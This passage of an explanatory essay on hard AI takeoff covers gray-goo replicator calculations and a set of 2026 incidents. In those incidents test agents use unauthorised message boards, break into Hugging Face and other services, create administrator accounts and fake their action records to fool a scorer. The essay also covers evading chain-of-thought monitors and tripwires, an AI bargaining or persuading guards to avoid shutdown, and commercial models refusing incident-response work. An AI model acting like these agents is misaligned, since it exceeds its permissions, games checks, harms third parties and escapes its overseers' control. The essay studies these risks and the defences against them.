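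The cap on b, which is a probability and so cannot exceed 1, matters more. Luuk finds that raising b from 0.9 to 1 makes a searcher only 2% to 12% faster, and concludes that further intelligence would add little. His model guarantees this, because even a perfect searcher can only choose from a given list of ideas. A real superintelligence might think of an idea that wasn't on the list, or find a route to its goal that needs 20 discoveries instead of 100. However, Luuk fairly points out that a perfect searcher knows which untested ideas will work, so it is already better than anything with incomplete knowledge could be.

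The model also leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone. Luuk replies that a prediction becomes knowledge only when an experiment confirms it, citing the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. But building a device doesn't always require confirming each prediction first. The Americans dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing a complete bomb of that design. They relied on theory and several years of experiments with the parts, so even a good theory can need a lot of testing before anyone can use it with confidence.

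Skipping tests would change the calculation a great deal. Suppose each test takes a week, and the abler searcher designs ten successive steps at once and tests only the finished result. Each step has a 90.1% chance of being right, so all ten are right about 35% of the time. The searcher would need nearly three attempts on average for each block of ten, and about 28 weeks for all 100 steps instead of 111. The less able searcher, with a 10.9% chance at each step, would almost never get ten right in a row. Even for two steps without a test between them, the abler searcher is about 68 times as likely to get both right, well above Luuk's ceiling of nine. These figures assume that a failed attempt doesn't damage anything and that the steps can fail independently, neither of which is certain.

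The simulation does not represent how people reuse earlier results. An engineer who has learned how one joint behaves can apply that knowledge to a hundred others. Each simulated test also shows only whether a single idea works. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 ingredients works and mixing in the others does no harm. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Testing half of them together, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, finds the right one in ten tests.

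Luuk calls the fixed time per test the model's strongest assumption. He accepts that a superintelligence could make later experiments much quicker by inventing a faster way to test things, but adds that the new method would itself need testing. That is true, yet if a month of development produced an instrument that cut each test from a week to an hour, it would save more than a month over the next five tests.

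### Testing many ideas at once

A system with enough money could run many experiments at once. Luuk argues that this often can't shorten the wait for the important ones, because many depend on earlier results. Running experiments in parallel also requires many laboratories and permissions, which are forms of control.

If the 100 successes must still come one after another, parallel tests mainly help the less able searcher. With 20 independent tests at a time, it would find at least one success in about 90% of weeks and finish in about 111 weeks, as fast as the more able searcher running one test at a time. Neither could finish in less than 100 weeks, however many laboratories it used, because each step takes at least a week.

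But if the 100 steps don't depend on one another, a more capable searcher could work on all of them at once and would finish in less than three weeks on average. If the work has ten successive stages with ten independent steps in each, it would take about 18 weeks. So the total number of discoveries matters much less than the length of the longest chain in which each discovery depends on the one before. Nobody knows how long that chain is for a molecular machine.

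A system could also combine parallel testing with the gamble on untested steps. Its chance of getting all 100 steps right in a single untested design is about one in 34,000. If it had 34,000 different designs made at once, and their errors were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one worked, and the whole attempt would take no more than a week. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, since one mistaken belief about how the parts behave could ruin every design. The laboratories would also have to accept 34,000 orders from the same unknown customer.

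## How fast replicating machines could spread: Freitas's calculation

Suppose one of those designs worked and produced a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from the materials around it. One microscopic replicator could do very little, so the danger depends on the doubling time, which is how long a population of replicators takes to double. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic attempt to calculate how quickly such machines could consume the living world, a process it calls "global ecophagy". Freitas, who worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, thought replicators able to eat every kind of living matter were highly unlikely to arise by accident because designing them would take a long and deliberate effort, but a superintelligence that wanted them could make that effort.

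### A hundred doublings

A bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, and the carbon in all living things weighs about 10¹⁵ kilograms. A replicator the size of a bacterium would have to multiply its mass by 10³⁰ to use all that carbon, which takes about 100 doublings. The fastest bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes. At 20 minutes per doubling, this would take 33 hours, and at one day per doubling it would take 100 days.

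Almost all of the growth comes at the end. In the 33-hour case, the replicators together weigh about a tonne after 20 hours and about a billion tonnes after 30.

Freitas considered smaller and faster machines. He estimated that the simplest suitable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds, using two arms that each made about a million precise placements per second. If each new part started work as soon as it was finished, the replicators could convert the biosphere in a little over two hours. He also tried a copying time of one second, which gives 76 seconds for the whole planet, but thought this was probably unachievable. Arms moving that fast would produce a lot of heat and make many more mistakes.

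Wind at a typical speed of 10 metres per second would take about a month to spread replicators from one release site across the whole planet. With 100 evenly spaced sites it would take three days, and with 10,000 sites six hours. A shortage of some chemical element could also slow the replicators. The designs Freitas examined use far more sulphur than living matter contains, which might make copying up to 41 times slower. A process that would otherwise take two hours would then take three or four days.

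Replicators would have plenty of energy available from living matter. The living matter on a square metre of land holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, at least ten times what sunlight delivers there in a cloudless eight-hour day. Ordinary rock contains very little usable energy, so replicators would gain more by consuming living things.

### The heat limit

All that energy eventually turns into heat. Freitas assumed that replicators would release about 100 megajoules (MJ) for each kilogram of new machine, Drexler's estimate for designs that aren't specially made to save energy. Building 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines would then release 10²³ joules.

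The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Over the 33 hours, the replicators would release heat at an average of about seven times that rate. But half of the heat would come in the last 20 minutes, at roughly 350 times the rate of absorbed sunlight. Long before then, water would boil and the replicators' food would start to burn. At this level of efficiency, they couldn't convert the biosphere in hours. The attempt would also be easy to see, because their heat would pass 1% of absorbed sunlight about five hours before the calculated end.

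Freitas then calculated that the process would take about 20 months if the replicators warmed the Earth by only about 4°C, which he considered near the threshold for immediate detection in climate measurements. He allowed 100 MJ for each of the 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, or 5 × 10²³ joules in total. A surface 4°C warmer radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more into space, so it would need 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 19 months, to radiate that much heat.

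The energy total looks too high. Drexler's 100 MJ is for each kilogram of finished machine, and living matter contains only enough carbon to make about a quarter of its own weight in machines. According to the same paper, burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, and replicators that feed on it could hardly release five times as much. With a total of 10²³ joules, the 20 months shrinks to less than four months.

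The result also depends on how efficient the replicators are. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, pointed out that a designer who wanted to avoid detection would try to save energy, so an estimate that assumes no such effort is the wrong one to use. Plants use about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. If replicators used 10 MJ, he argued, a faster case in Freitas's paper, where the surface reaches 27°C, would take three weeks instead of seven months. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ was possible in theory, though nobody had a design that could achieve it.

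Here are the shortest times for converting the biosphere, calculated with the paper's heat model and 10²³ joules for the less efficient machines. The model ignores the greenhouse effect, so Earth's starting temperature is 8°C.

| Highest surface temperature | 100 MJ per kilogram | 10 MJ per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 4 months | 12 days |
| 27°C | 3 weeks | 2 days |
| 100°C | 3 days | 8 hours |

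Heat therefore rules out a two-hour conversion at either efficiency, but it doesn't guarantee that conversion would take 20 months. Finney also found the 20-month case absurd because it assumes that the replicators avoid detection until they have consumed everything. People would notice the loss of New York without having to measure the global temperature.

### Replicators that run on sunlight

Replicators that ran on sunlight would largely escape the heat limit, because the Earth would absorb most of that energy anyway. Freitas considered specks of airborne dust that take their carbon from carbon dioxide. He thought them very difficult to build but possible in theory. Each would copy itself in about 46 minutes. Starting from one speck, they could block the Sun in two days, using only about 0.2% of the carbon in the air. (This ignores the time they would need to spread around the world.)

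Instruments could detect a 1% dimming of sunlight, but only three and a half hours before the sky went dark. Freitas suggested that better dust monitors might detect the specks when their total mass was a hundred-millionth of its final value, which would give about 14 hours of warning.

As a defence, Freitas proposed a fleet of flying machines, launched from a million sites, that would drag a fine net through the whole atmosphere. One sweep would take about 24 hours, so a fleet launched when the sky first dimmed would still be sweeping when it went dark. He thought the fleet could catch up, because the specks would shade one another and stop multiplying exponentially. People can survive a few dark days, but they would need to have the machines ready at all million sites beforehand.

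In his reply to the paper, Yudkowsky argued that the specks might copy themselves even faster. The calculation assumes that a single broken chemical bond disables a speck, so each one carries a thick shield against ultraviolet light. This assumption is cautious for showing that such machines are possible, but it may understate how fast they could copy themselves. A speck that tolerated damage could have a thinner shield, which would make it smaller and quicker to copy itself.

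### Killing people without converting the biosphere

The heat limit protects forests much better than it protects people. Turning the 5 × 10¹¹ kilograms of human bodies into machines would release 5 × 10¹⁹ joules. Spread over one day, that is about half a percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Even if heating at that rate continued for years, it would warm the planet by only about 0.3°C. Anyone nearby would notice the heat, about 70 kilowatts per person, but it wouldn't slow the machines much.

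Killing people also doesn't require converting biomass into machines. A poison or a disease acts on a body thousands of times heavier than itself. A system could also starve people by destroying crops, which are a small part of the world's biomass, most of which is trees and bacteria. If it wants people out of the way, it needs only enough mass to kill them or make them helpless.

Replicators could reach a very large mass before heat slowed their growth. In the 27°C case with a copying time of 100 seconds, growth stays exponential until the machines weigh about 50 million tonnes, a tenth of the weight of all human bodies. If nothing delayed their spread, they would reach that mass in less than two hours. The months in the calculation come from the slower growth after that point, when people might already be dead.

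Freitas described this danger under the heading "Malicious Ecophagy", in which an attacker first multiplies as quietly as possible, then stops copying and starts destroying. His 20-month figure doesn't apply to such an attack, because the attacker never tries to convert the biosphere.

### Growth through robot factories

A superintelligence without microscopic replicators might still have machines that reproduce. Robots could build factories that make more robots, along with the mines, power stations and chip plants they need. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill divide this growth into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human labour, and finally machines build with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week, and how natural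 resources might limit growth.

Robot production currently grows far more slowly, doubling about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Production can't rise far above that trend until new factories open, and a shortage of high-precision gears currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today a new factory is of little use without people to staff it, so most output goes to consumption. An automated economy could make its own workers and put nearly all its output into further growth. With production methods from 2017, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays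 are included. The first doubling of total production would take several years, because there are now few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* examines how fast replication could become with better technology. It concentrates on energy, because a power system can't reproduce faster than it generates the energy needed to build another one. A solar panel that takes 100 MJ to make and produces 10 MJ a day needs ten days to generate the energy for its replacement. Today's panels take about a year, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designed a plastic solar film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts one year. Counting the cables, batteries and factories as well, he found a minimum doubling time of between ten days and a month. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains and might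 slow growth further.

These estimates are better evidence than comparisons with living things. Advocates of fast growth sometimes cite fruit fly populations, which can double in days. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) considers this weak evidence on its own, because nobody knows whether the comparison holds for AI-built machines. Some algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or send power across a continent. Binder couldn't rule out a doubling time of several days for nanotechnology that did all its work locally.

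The airborne specks could double in under an hour because they are so thin. They contain less than a gram of material for every square metre of sunlight they catch, over a hundred times less than Binder's film, so they take much less time to collect as much energy as was used to build them. But they can do little except copy themselves and block light.

In a one-week takeoff, an economy that doubles every year grows by 1.3%, and one that doubles every ten days grows by about 60%. A system that depended on factories would therefore end the week with roughly the physical resources it started with, or whatever it could take from people. It would be superintelligent long before it could rearrange the planet, which would give people more time to respond unless it had already made itself impossible to switch off.

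Factories are also much easier to see than microscopic machines, but people might not want to stop the factories. Binder expects investors to rush to build robots, and expects countries that refuse to allow them to fall behind countries that do. A system with bad aims could let its owners pay for the factories it would later use against them.

### An opponent that plans around the defences

Freitas concluded that people who were watching carefully could detect the machines early in every case he examined. He recommended infrared satellites to look for unexplained hot spots, direct sampling of land, sea and air, and a long research programme on countermeasures. He also called for an immediate international ban on experiments with machines that forage and copy themselves in the wild.

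A careful opponent could keep the heat from replicators below the level that satellites can detect. A thousand tonnes of replicators doubling once a day would release about 1.2 billion watts, about as much as a large power station produces. Spread across a million places, they would release 1.2 kilowatts in each, about as much as an electric heater. Freitas accepts that thermal monitoring could miss slow growth, so defenders would have to search for the machines themselves.

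For that search, Freitas imagined 10²¹ microscopic sentries that enter and inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Together they would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts. He calculated that they would find a milligram of hostile machines in a giant redwood within a tenth of a second.

Finney pointed out that the sentries would be among the most advanced nanotechnology anyone could imagine, while the replicators they hunt are less efficient than plants. He thought replicators could wipe out the world ten times over before anyone finished building such a sentry system. Yudkowsky agreed and added that if sentries can detect replicators, replicators may be able to detect sentries and hide from them. He argued that people can't reliably protect their own computers, even though they can inspect every byte of memory. The figure of a tenth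 of a second assumes that the replicators don't try to evade the sentries.

Freitas gave three reasons why defenders might nevertheless win. They can build their machines in advance, those machines don't have to copy themselves while fighting, and breaking a complicated machine usually takes less effort than making one. All three help against replicators that are still multiplying, but he conceded that once the attackers stop copying themselves and start destroying, only building in advance remains fully effective. A later book, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, restates his conclusion as a belief that countermeasures should be feasible but will take significant effort to develop and deploy.

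Nobody has made that effort, and a hard takeoff would leave no time for it. People who started during the takeoff would probably have to ask an AI to design the sentries, then release 10²¹ of them into every living thing on Earth without time to check what the sentries would do.

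## How long people take to notice: the incidents of 2026 and a RAND exercise

People can improvise defences during a takeoff only once somebody notices that something is wrong. Nobody has measured how long that would take in a takeoff. But in 2026 AI agents, models that carry out long series of actions on computers by themselves, repeatedly did things their developers neither intended nor knew about, and many of the dates are public. The best-documented case is from July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets.

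### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some tasks were apparently impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of one every six or seven seconds. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on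 Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

The agents first got confidential data out of Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday, 11 July. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) reports that the agents went from their first foothold to full control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. By Sunday morning many agents had reached the end of their test runs, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Activity fell sharply, at least partly for that reason.

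Hugging Face made the break-in public on Thursday, 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not whose it was. It thought the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. In fact, most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI had never released.

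According to its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On Sunday, 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems, which the agents had also been attacking. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. Until that request, each company had only part of the evidence. OpenAI concluded that day, nine days after the break-in, that its own agents were the likely cause, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

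OpenAI took longer to shut everything down. It stopped the active ExploitGym tests soon after the alert, and in the first hours of 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, they found another version still running and shut it down too.

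The public also learned of the wider damage slowly. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the agents had broken into four accounts on four services. In one case, the agents took control of a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal on 9 July, but this did not become public until 28 July.

### Earlier warnings

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble almost eight weeks before they made the connection. In late May, one team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through an internal system and probing the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

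On 4 July the agents' activity crashed that internal system. OpenAI repaired it over the next two days and resumed the tests on 7 July. The repair also wiped the message board, but by the end of 8 July the agents had a new one and were back on the internet.

The responders in June had correctly worked out much of what the agents were doing, two weeks before the break-in. A better detector would not have fixed the two problems that remained. First, the responders didn't think the activity was serious enough to interrupt the test, perhaps because the test involved hacking and so hacking looked normal. Second, the knowledge didn't reach the people who needed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with the July outage were unaware of the message board.

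Something similar may have happened at Hugging Face, where the agents spread through the company's servers over a weekend. The security company Anzenna writes that Hugging Face's automated system detected the attack but did not raise the alert's priority, so it never called the staff on duty. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Hugging Face's announcement that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

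When Hugging Face began to analyse the attack, the commercial AI models it tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to a Chinese open model, run on its own machines, and got through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. People who first discovered during a hard takeoff that their models refused this work might not have time to find a substitute.

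### Other incidents of 2026

OpenAI was slower to report a case that involved the US government. On 18 June its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves older people. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after the company found out.

According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents from tests that the Israeli company Irregular oversaw. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed a setup mistake that left the models with internet access. He said the fix was simple and that Irregular made it the same day.

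But the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that the cases Anthropic disclosed on 30 July went back to April. If those are among the tests Lahav meant, "the same day" must be the day somebody noticed, which could have been months after the first breach.

OpenAI reacted faster in September than in June, when its staff let a run continue after seeing more worrying behaviour. The Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had made the event public and announced a wider pause covering all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

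Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a later case that did no harm. An agent had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. When OpenAI disclosed the event on 18 November, a few weeks after it happened, it suspected that training the model to resist malicious instructions had somehow caused this, but it still wasn't sure.

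### Thirty minutes to pause

After the July incident, OpenAI extended its use of automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. It now requires them whenever it trains or tests one of its stronger models with access to tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They don't have to find a further reason to stop it, as staff had tried to do with the run in June.

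The whole sequence could take an hour. In the halving example based on Ord's model, all the generations after the tenth would arrive in little more than an hour. Even so, the rule would be a great improvement on the three weeks between the alerts of 27 June and 19 July.

OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitors after the incident, using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour, so they may do worse on new kinds of misbehaviour. Even an alert that comes two weeks early, as the one in June did, helps only if people act on it.

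### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

A company that notices a rogue AI can switch off its own machines, but a government first has to find out whose machines are responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025, with different participants each time. The participants played senior US officials who had to agree on advice for the president.

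In the first turn, somebody has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. In Los Angeles 26 people are dead, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set about a week later, the officials learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

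The participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Essential partner |

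The officials could not do all of this at once. If they sent forces towards Taiwan in the first week, they would find it very hard to ask China for help in the second. A wrong guess could therefore do more damage than waiting, because it could make the right response impossible.

The exercise is weak evidence about how long it takes to identify an attacker, since its designers chose the one-week gap. Of the 50 participants, only seven were current or former officials of the rank they were playing, and most of the others were analysts. But the July incident suggests that a week was reasonable. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in, and Hugging Face's first two guesses about the model were wrong. Conditions were also fairly easy, because the agents belonged to an American company that was willing to talk to the victim, and they had left stolen credentials where its staff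 could find them.

Smith and colleagues note that a government would have limited ability to observe a rogue AI directly and would need information from whoever owned the affected networks. The participants therefore wanted a way to analyse AI systems and trace attacks quickly, possibly in partnership with AI companies.

In a takeoff that finished within Vinge's 100 hours, officials would never reach the exercise's second turn. They would have to choose a response while China, terrorists and a rogue AI were all still possible attackers. The participants identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

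### Reporting deadlines and the speed of a takeoff

Laws and codes set deadlines for reporting incidents but not for noticing them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, bases its deadlines on the type of harm. California's SB 53 normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

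Here are those deadlines among the intervals from the incidents and the exercise, with the shortest first:

| Time | Interval | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | From notifying OpenAI's staff of a severe alert to a pause, unless they show it is false | Company rule |
| 24 hours | From discovery to report, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury (SB 53) | Legal deadline |
| About 1 day | From OpenAI's alert of 19 July to its link with Hugging Face | Incident |
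| 2 days | From awareness to report, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure (EU code) | Voluntary deadline |
| 72 hours | From learning of an incident to report (RAISE Act) | Legal deadline |
| 5 days | From the Hugging Face break-in to public disclosure | Incident |
| 5 days at most | From OpenAI's event of 20 September to public disclosure | Incident |
| 5 days | From awareness to report, for a serious cybersecurity breach (EU code) | Voluntary deadline |
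| About 7 days | From the attack to a confirmed cause (RAND) | Exercise |
| 9 days | From the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's finding | Incident |
| 10 days | From awareness to report, for a death (EU code) | Voluntary deadline |
| 15 days | From discovery or awareness to report, for other critical incidents (SB 53) or other serious harm (EU code) | Legal and voluntary deadlines |
| 23 days | From OpenAI's alert of 27 June to its finding | Incident |
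| About 8 weeks | From the first sighting at OpenAI to its finding | Incident |
| 84 days | From access to the Medicare portal to telling the government | Incident |

A takeoff lasting only minutes could be over before any of these intervals had passed. In one lasting several hours, only OpenAI's 30-minute rule would be quick enough to matter. A 100-hour takeoff that started when the agents first got data out of Hugging Face would have finished on the morning of Wednesday, 15 July, a day before the public heard of the break-in and five days before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

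The legal deadlines start only when the developer knows about an incident, so they are less suited to a takeoff of several days than they look. A company that took nine days to recognise an incident and then used the full 15 days allowed by SB 53 would report it on day 24. Some incidents may not qualify at all. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody. The law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

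People might react much faster to something that was obviously dangerous. The agents in July did little visible damage. A Hugging Face employee whom Forlini quotes said that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. People would notice 26 deaths in Los Angeles in less than eight weeks, though they might still need a week to find the cause. An automatic alarm connected to an automatic shutdown could also act in less time than any listed in the table. OpenAI is working towards that for severe cases and is building a system that ends a test if the staff it notifies don't respond.

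On the other hand, the table includes only incidents that somebody eventually noticed, so it leaves out any that are still undiscovered and may have gone unnoticed for longer. The systems involved were also far from superintelligent, and people could still stop them. According to Hindustan Times, a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI. For more than a week in July, OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents, but it could stop their tests once it tried. In a hard takeoff, people might no longer be able to stop the AI by the time they tried.

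A more capable system might also hide better. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied aimed to tamper with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records they examined contained successful small fakes. In these cases, the agents aimed to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people, and did little to disguise their reasoning. One reasoned that its thoughts might not be logged. OpenAI's new monitors rely on reading such thoughts, so they would be much less useful against a system that knew about the monitors and had something to hide.

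## What could be done within minutes, hours or days: RAND's three options

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside human control in ways its makers and users did not intend. People's options depend on how far it has spread and how much time they have left to act when they notice it. If it is still on one company's machines, somebody may be able to switch it off. If it has copied itself around the world, the measures that might reach every copy would take days and could do terrible damage.

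*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three of these global measures: nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI programs that attack the rogue one. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, chose them because they could conceivably reach the whole world and the United States might be able to carry them out alone at short notice. He set aside local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, though he thinks an overall strategy would probably need them.

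Here are the main proposals, in rough order of the time they need once the preparations are complete:

| Time | Measure | Who decides | What must already exist | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to minutes | Automatic shutdown | The developer, in advance | A good detector and a switch the AI can't reach | The AI avoids the detector or has already left |
| Minutes to hours | Asking or bargaining | Whoever can make a binding promise | An AI that is willing to stop or believes the promise | It refuses, or agrees and carries on |
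| Hours | Cutting power to data centres | Their owners, grid operators or a government | A list of sites, legal authority and staff on call | Copies are running elsewhere |
| A day or more | Internet shutdown | Several governments and many companies | Agreements, and another way to communicate | The AI finds other connections |
| Days | Nuclear pulses | The US president | Enough weapons, and other nuclear powers' trust | Shielded machines survive, or a war starts |
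| Days | Specialised AI | Governments and developers | A tested program that people can control | It loses, or becomes a second rogue AI |

### Minutes: tripwires and automatic shutdown

In his 2014 book, Bostrom used "tripwire" to mean an automatic test that shuts an AI down if it finds signs of danger, perhaps without the AI knowing the test exists. A tripwire might react to a sudden jump in ability or an attempt to reach the internet. Developers could install a fake internet connection that triggers a shutdown when used.

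The developer has to decide beforehand what counts as danger and which machines will stop, so nobody needs to deliberate when the tripwire fires. That makes this the only measure in the table that could work in a takeoff lasting minutes. But the off switch must be out of the AI's reach. OpenAI's agents created 22 administrator accounts in July, and a switch that any administrator could disable would not have stopped them.

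A tripwire detects only what its designers thought to look for, and an AI that knows about it can try to avoid it. Bostrom doubted that people could build a tripwire that would reliably contain a full superintelligence, and saw tripwires mainly as a temporary safeguard during development. But a takeoff starts with a system of roughly human ability, and a tripwire that fires early enough only has to stop that system.

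After a shutdown, people have to use the time gained to find the fault, and somebody has to decide whether to switch the system back on. When OpenAI resumed its tests after the crash of 4 July, the agents were back on the internet within two days.

### How often an automatic shutdown would fire by mistake

Suppose an automatic shutdown checks a harmless system once a day, and each check has a 0.1% chance of triggering it by mistake. On average, it will shut the system down wrongly once every 1,000 days, or about once every three years. Most companies could probably tolerate that.

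But a daily check is no use against a takeoff that lasts a few hours. If the shutdown checks more often with the same error rate, false alarms become much more frequent:

| Frequency of checks | Average time between false alarms at 0.1% per check | Error rate needed for one false alarm in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1,000 days | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hourly | 42 days | 1 in 24,000 |
| Every minute | 17 hours | 1 in 1.4 million |

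Checks a minute apart would often repeat the same mistake, so there would probably be fewer separate incidents than this. Still, a shutdown fast enough for a hard takeoff needs a far more accurate detector than a slower shutdown does.

The developer could require two detectors to agree. If their errors are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on any given day, both will raise a false alarm on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if each catches 90% of real emergencies, the pair will catch only 81%.

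False alarms also affect how people treat real ones. If a real emergency happened once a century, the daily check would produce more than 30 false alarms for each real one. After a dozen false alarms, staff might start overriding the shutdown. In June, OpenAI's staff let the test continue despite a correct alert.

A mistake would do far more harm with some of these measures than with others. A company that wrongly stops a training run loses some computing time. If a government wrongly shut down the internet, people could die, and a mistaken nuclear explosion could start a war. Automating the shutdown of a few machines is therefore reasonable, but the global measures need careful human judgement, and a hard takeoff may leave no time for it.

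### Asking and bargaining

People could ask the system to stop, which takes seconds. A corrigible system, one that accepts correction, would do it. A system with bad goals might refuse, or say it had stopped and carry on. Asking is worth trying, but someone would have to check independently that the system had stopped.

Bargaining might work on a system that still has something to fear. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a scenario in which a model escapes from its developers but decides that designing its own successor is too risky, because unless it solves the alignment problem first, the successor might not share its goals. The essay discusses kill switches as a source of leverage over such a model. People and the model would also share an interest in avoiding an uncontrolled successor. In a hard takeoff, that shared interest has probably gone, because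 the system has either solved the alignment problem or built a successor without solving it.

The more likely an AI is to win a conflict, the more people would have to offer it to avoid one. Suppose a system thinks it has a 60% chance of defeating humanity and taking everything, and would get nothing if it lost. If it cares only about its average share, it should prefer a promise of 70% to fighting, as long as it thinks people are at least 86% likely to keep their word. A few days later its chance of winning might be 99%, and people would then have to offer it at least 99% of everything. They would therefore have to make their offer early, probably before anyone had the authority to make it.

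Anyone bargaining with the system would also need a reason to trust it. They can punish it for breaking the agreement only while they can still switch it off, and after that they have to rely on its goals. Bargaining might gain them a few useful days or persuade a weak system to surrender without doing harm, but it can't replace alignment in a strong one.

The system could also try to persuade the person at the switch. In an experiment, Yudkowsky played a confined superintelligence and tried to talk a human guard into letting him out. He often succeeded, according to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on another RAND paper. The RAND paper suggested requiring several people to act together before anyone can bypass a control. If an AI must persuade all of five guards who decide independently, and has a 50% chance with each, its chance of getting out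 is about 3%.

The same rule would be disastrous for an off switch. If all five people had to agree to shut the system down, the AI would need to persuade only one of them to refuse, and its chance of success would be 97%. It makes more sense to require all five to consent before a system is released, but let any one of them shut it down. This would cause more false alarms, because one person's mistake would be enough to trigger a shutdown.

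### Hours: cutting power to data centres

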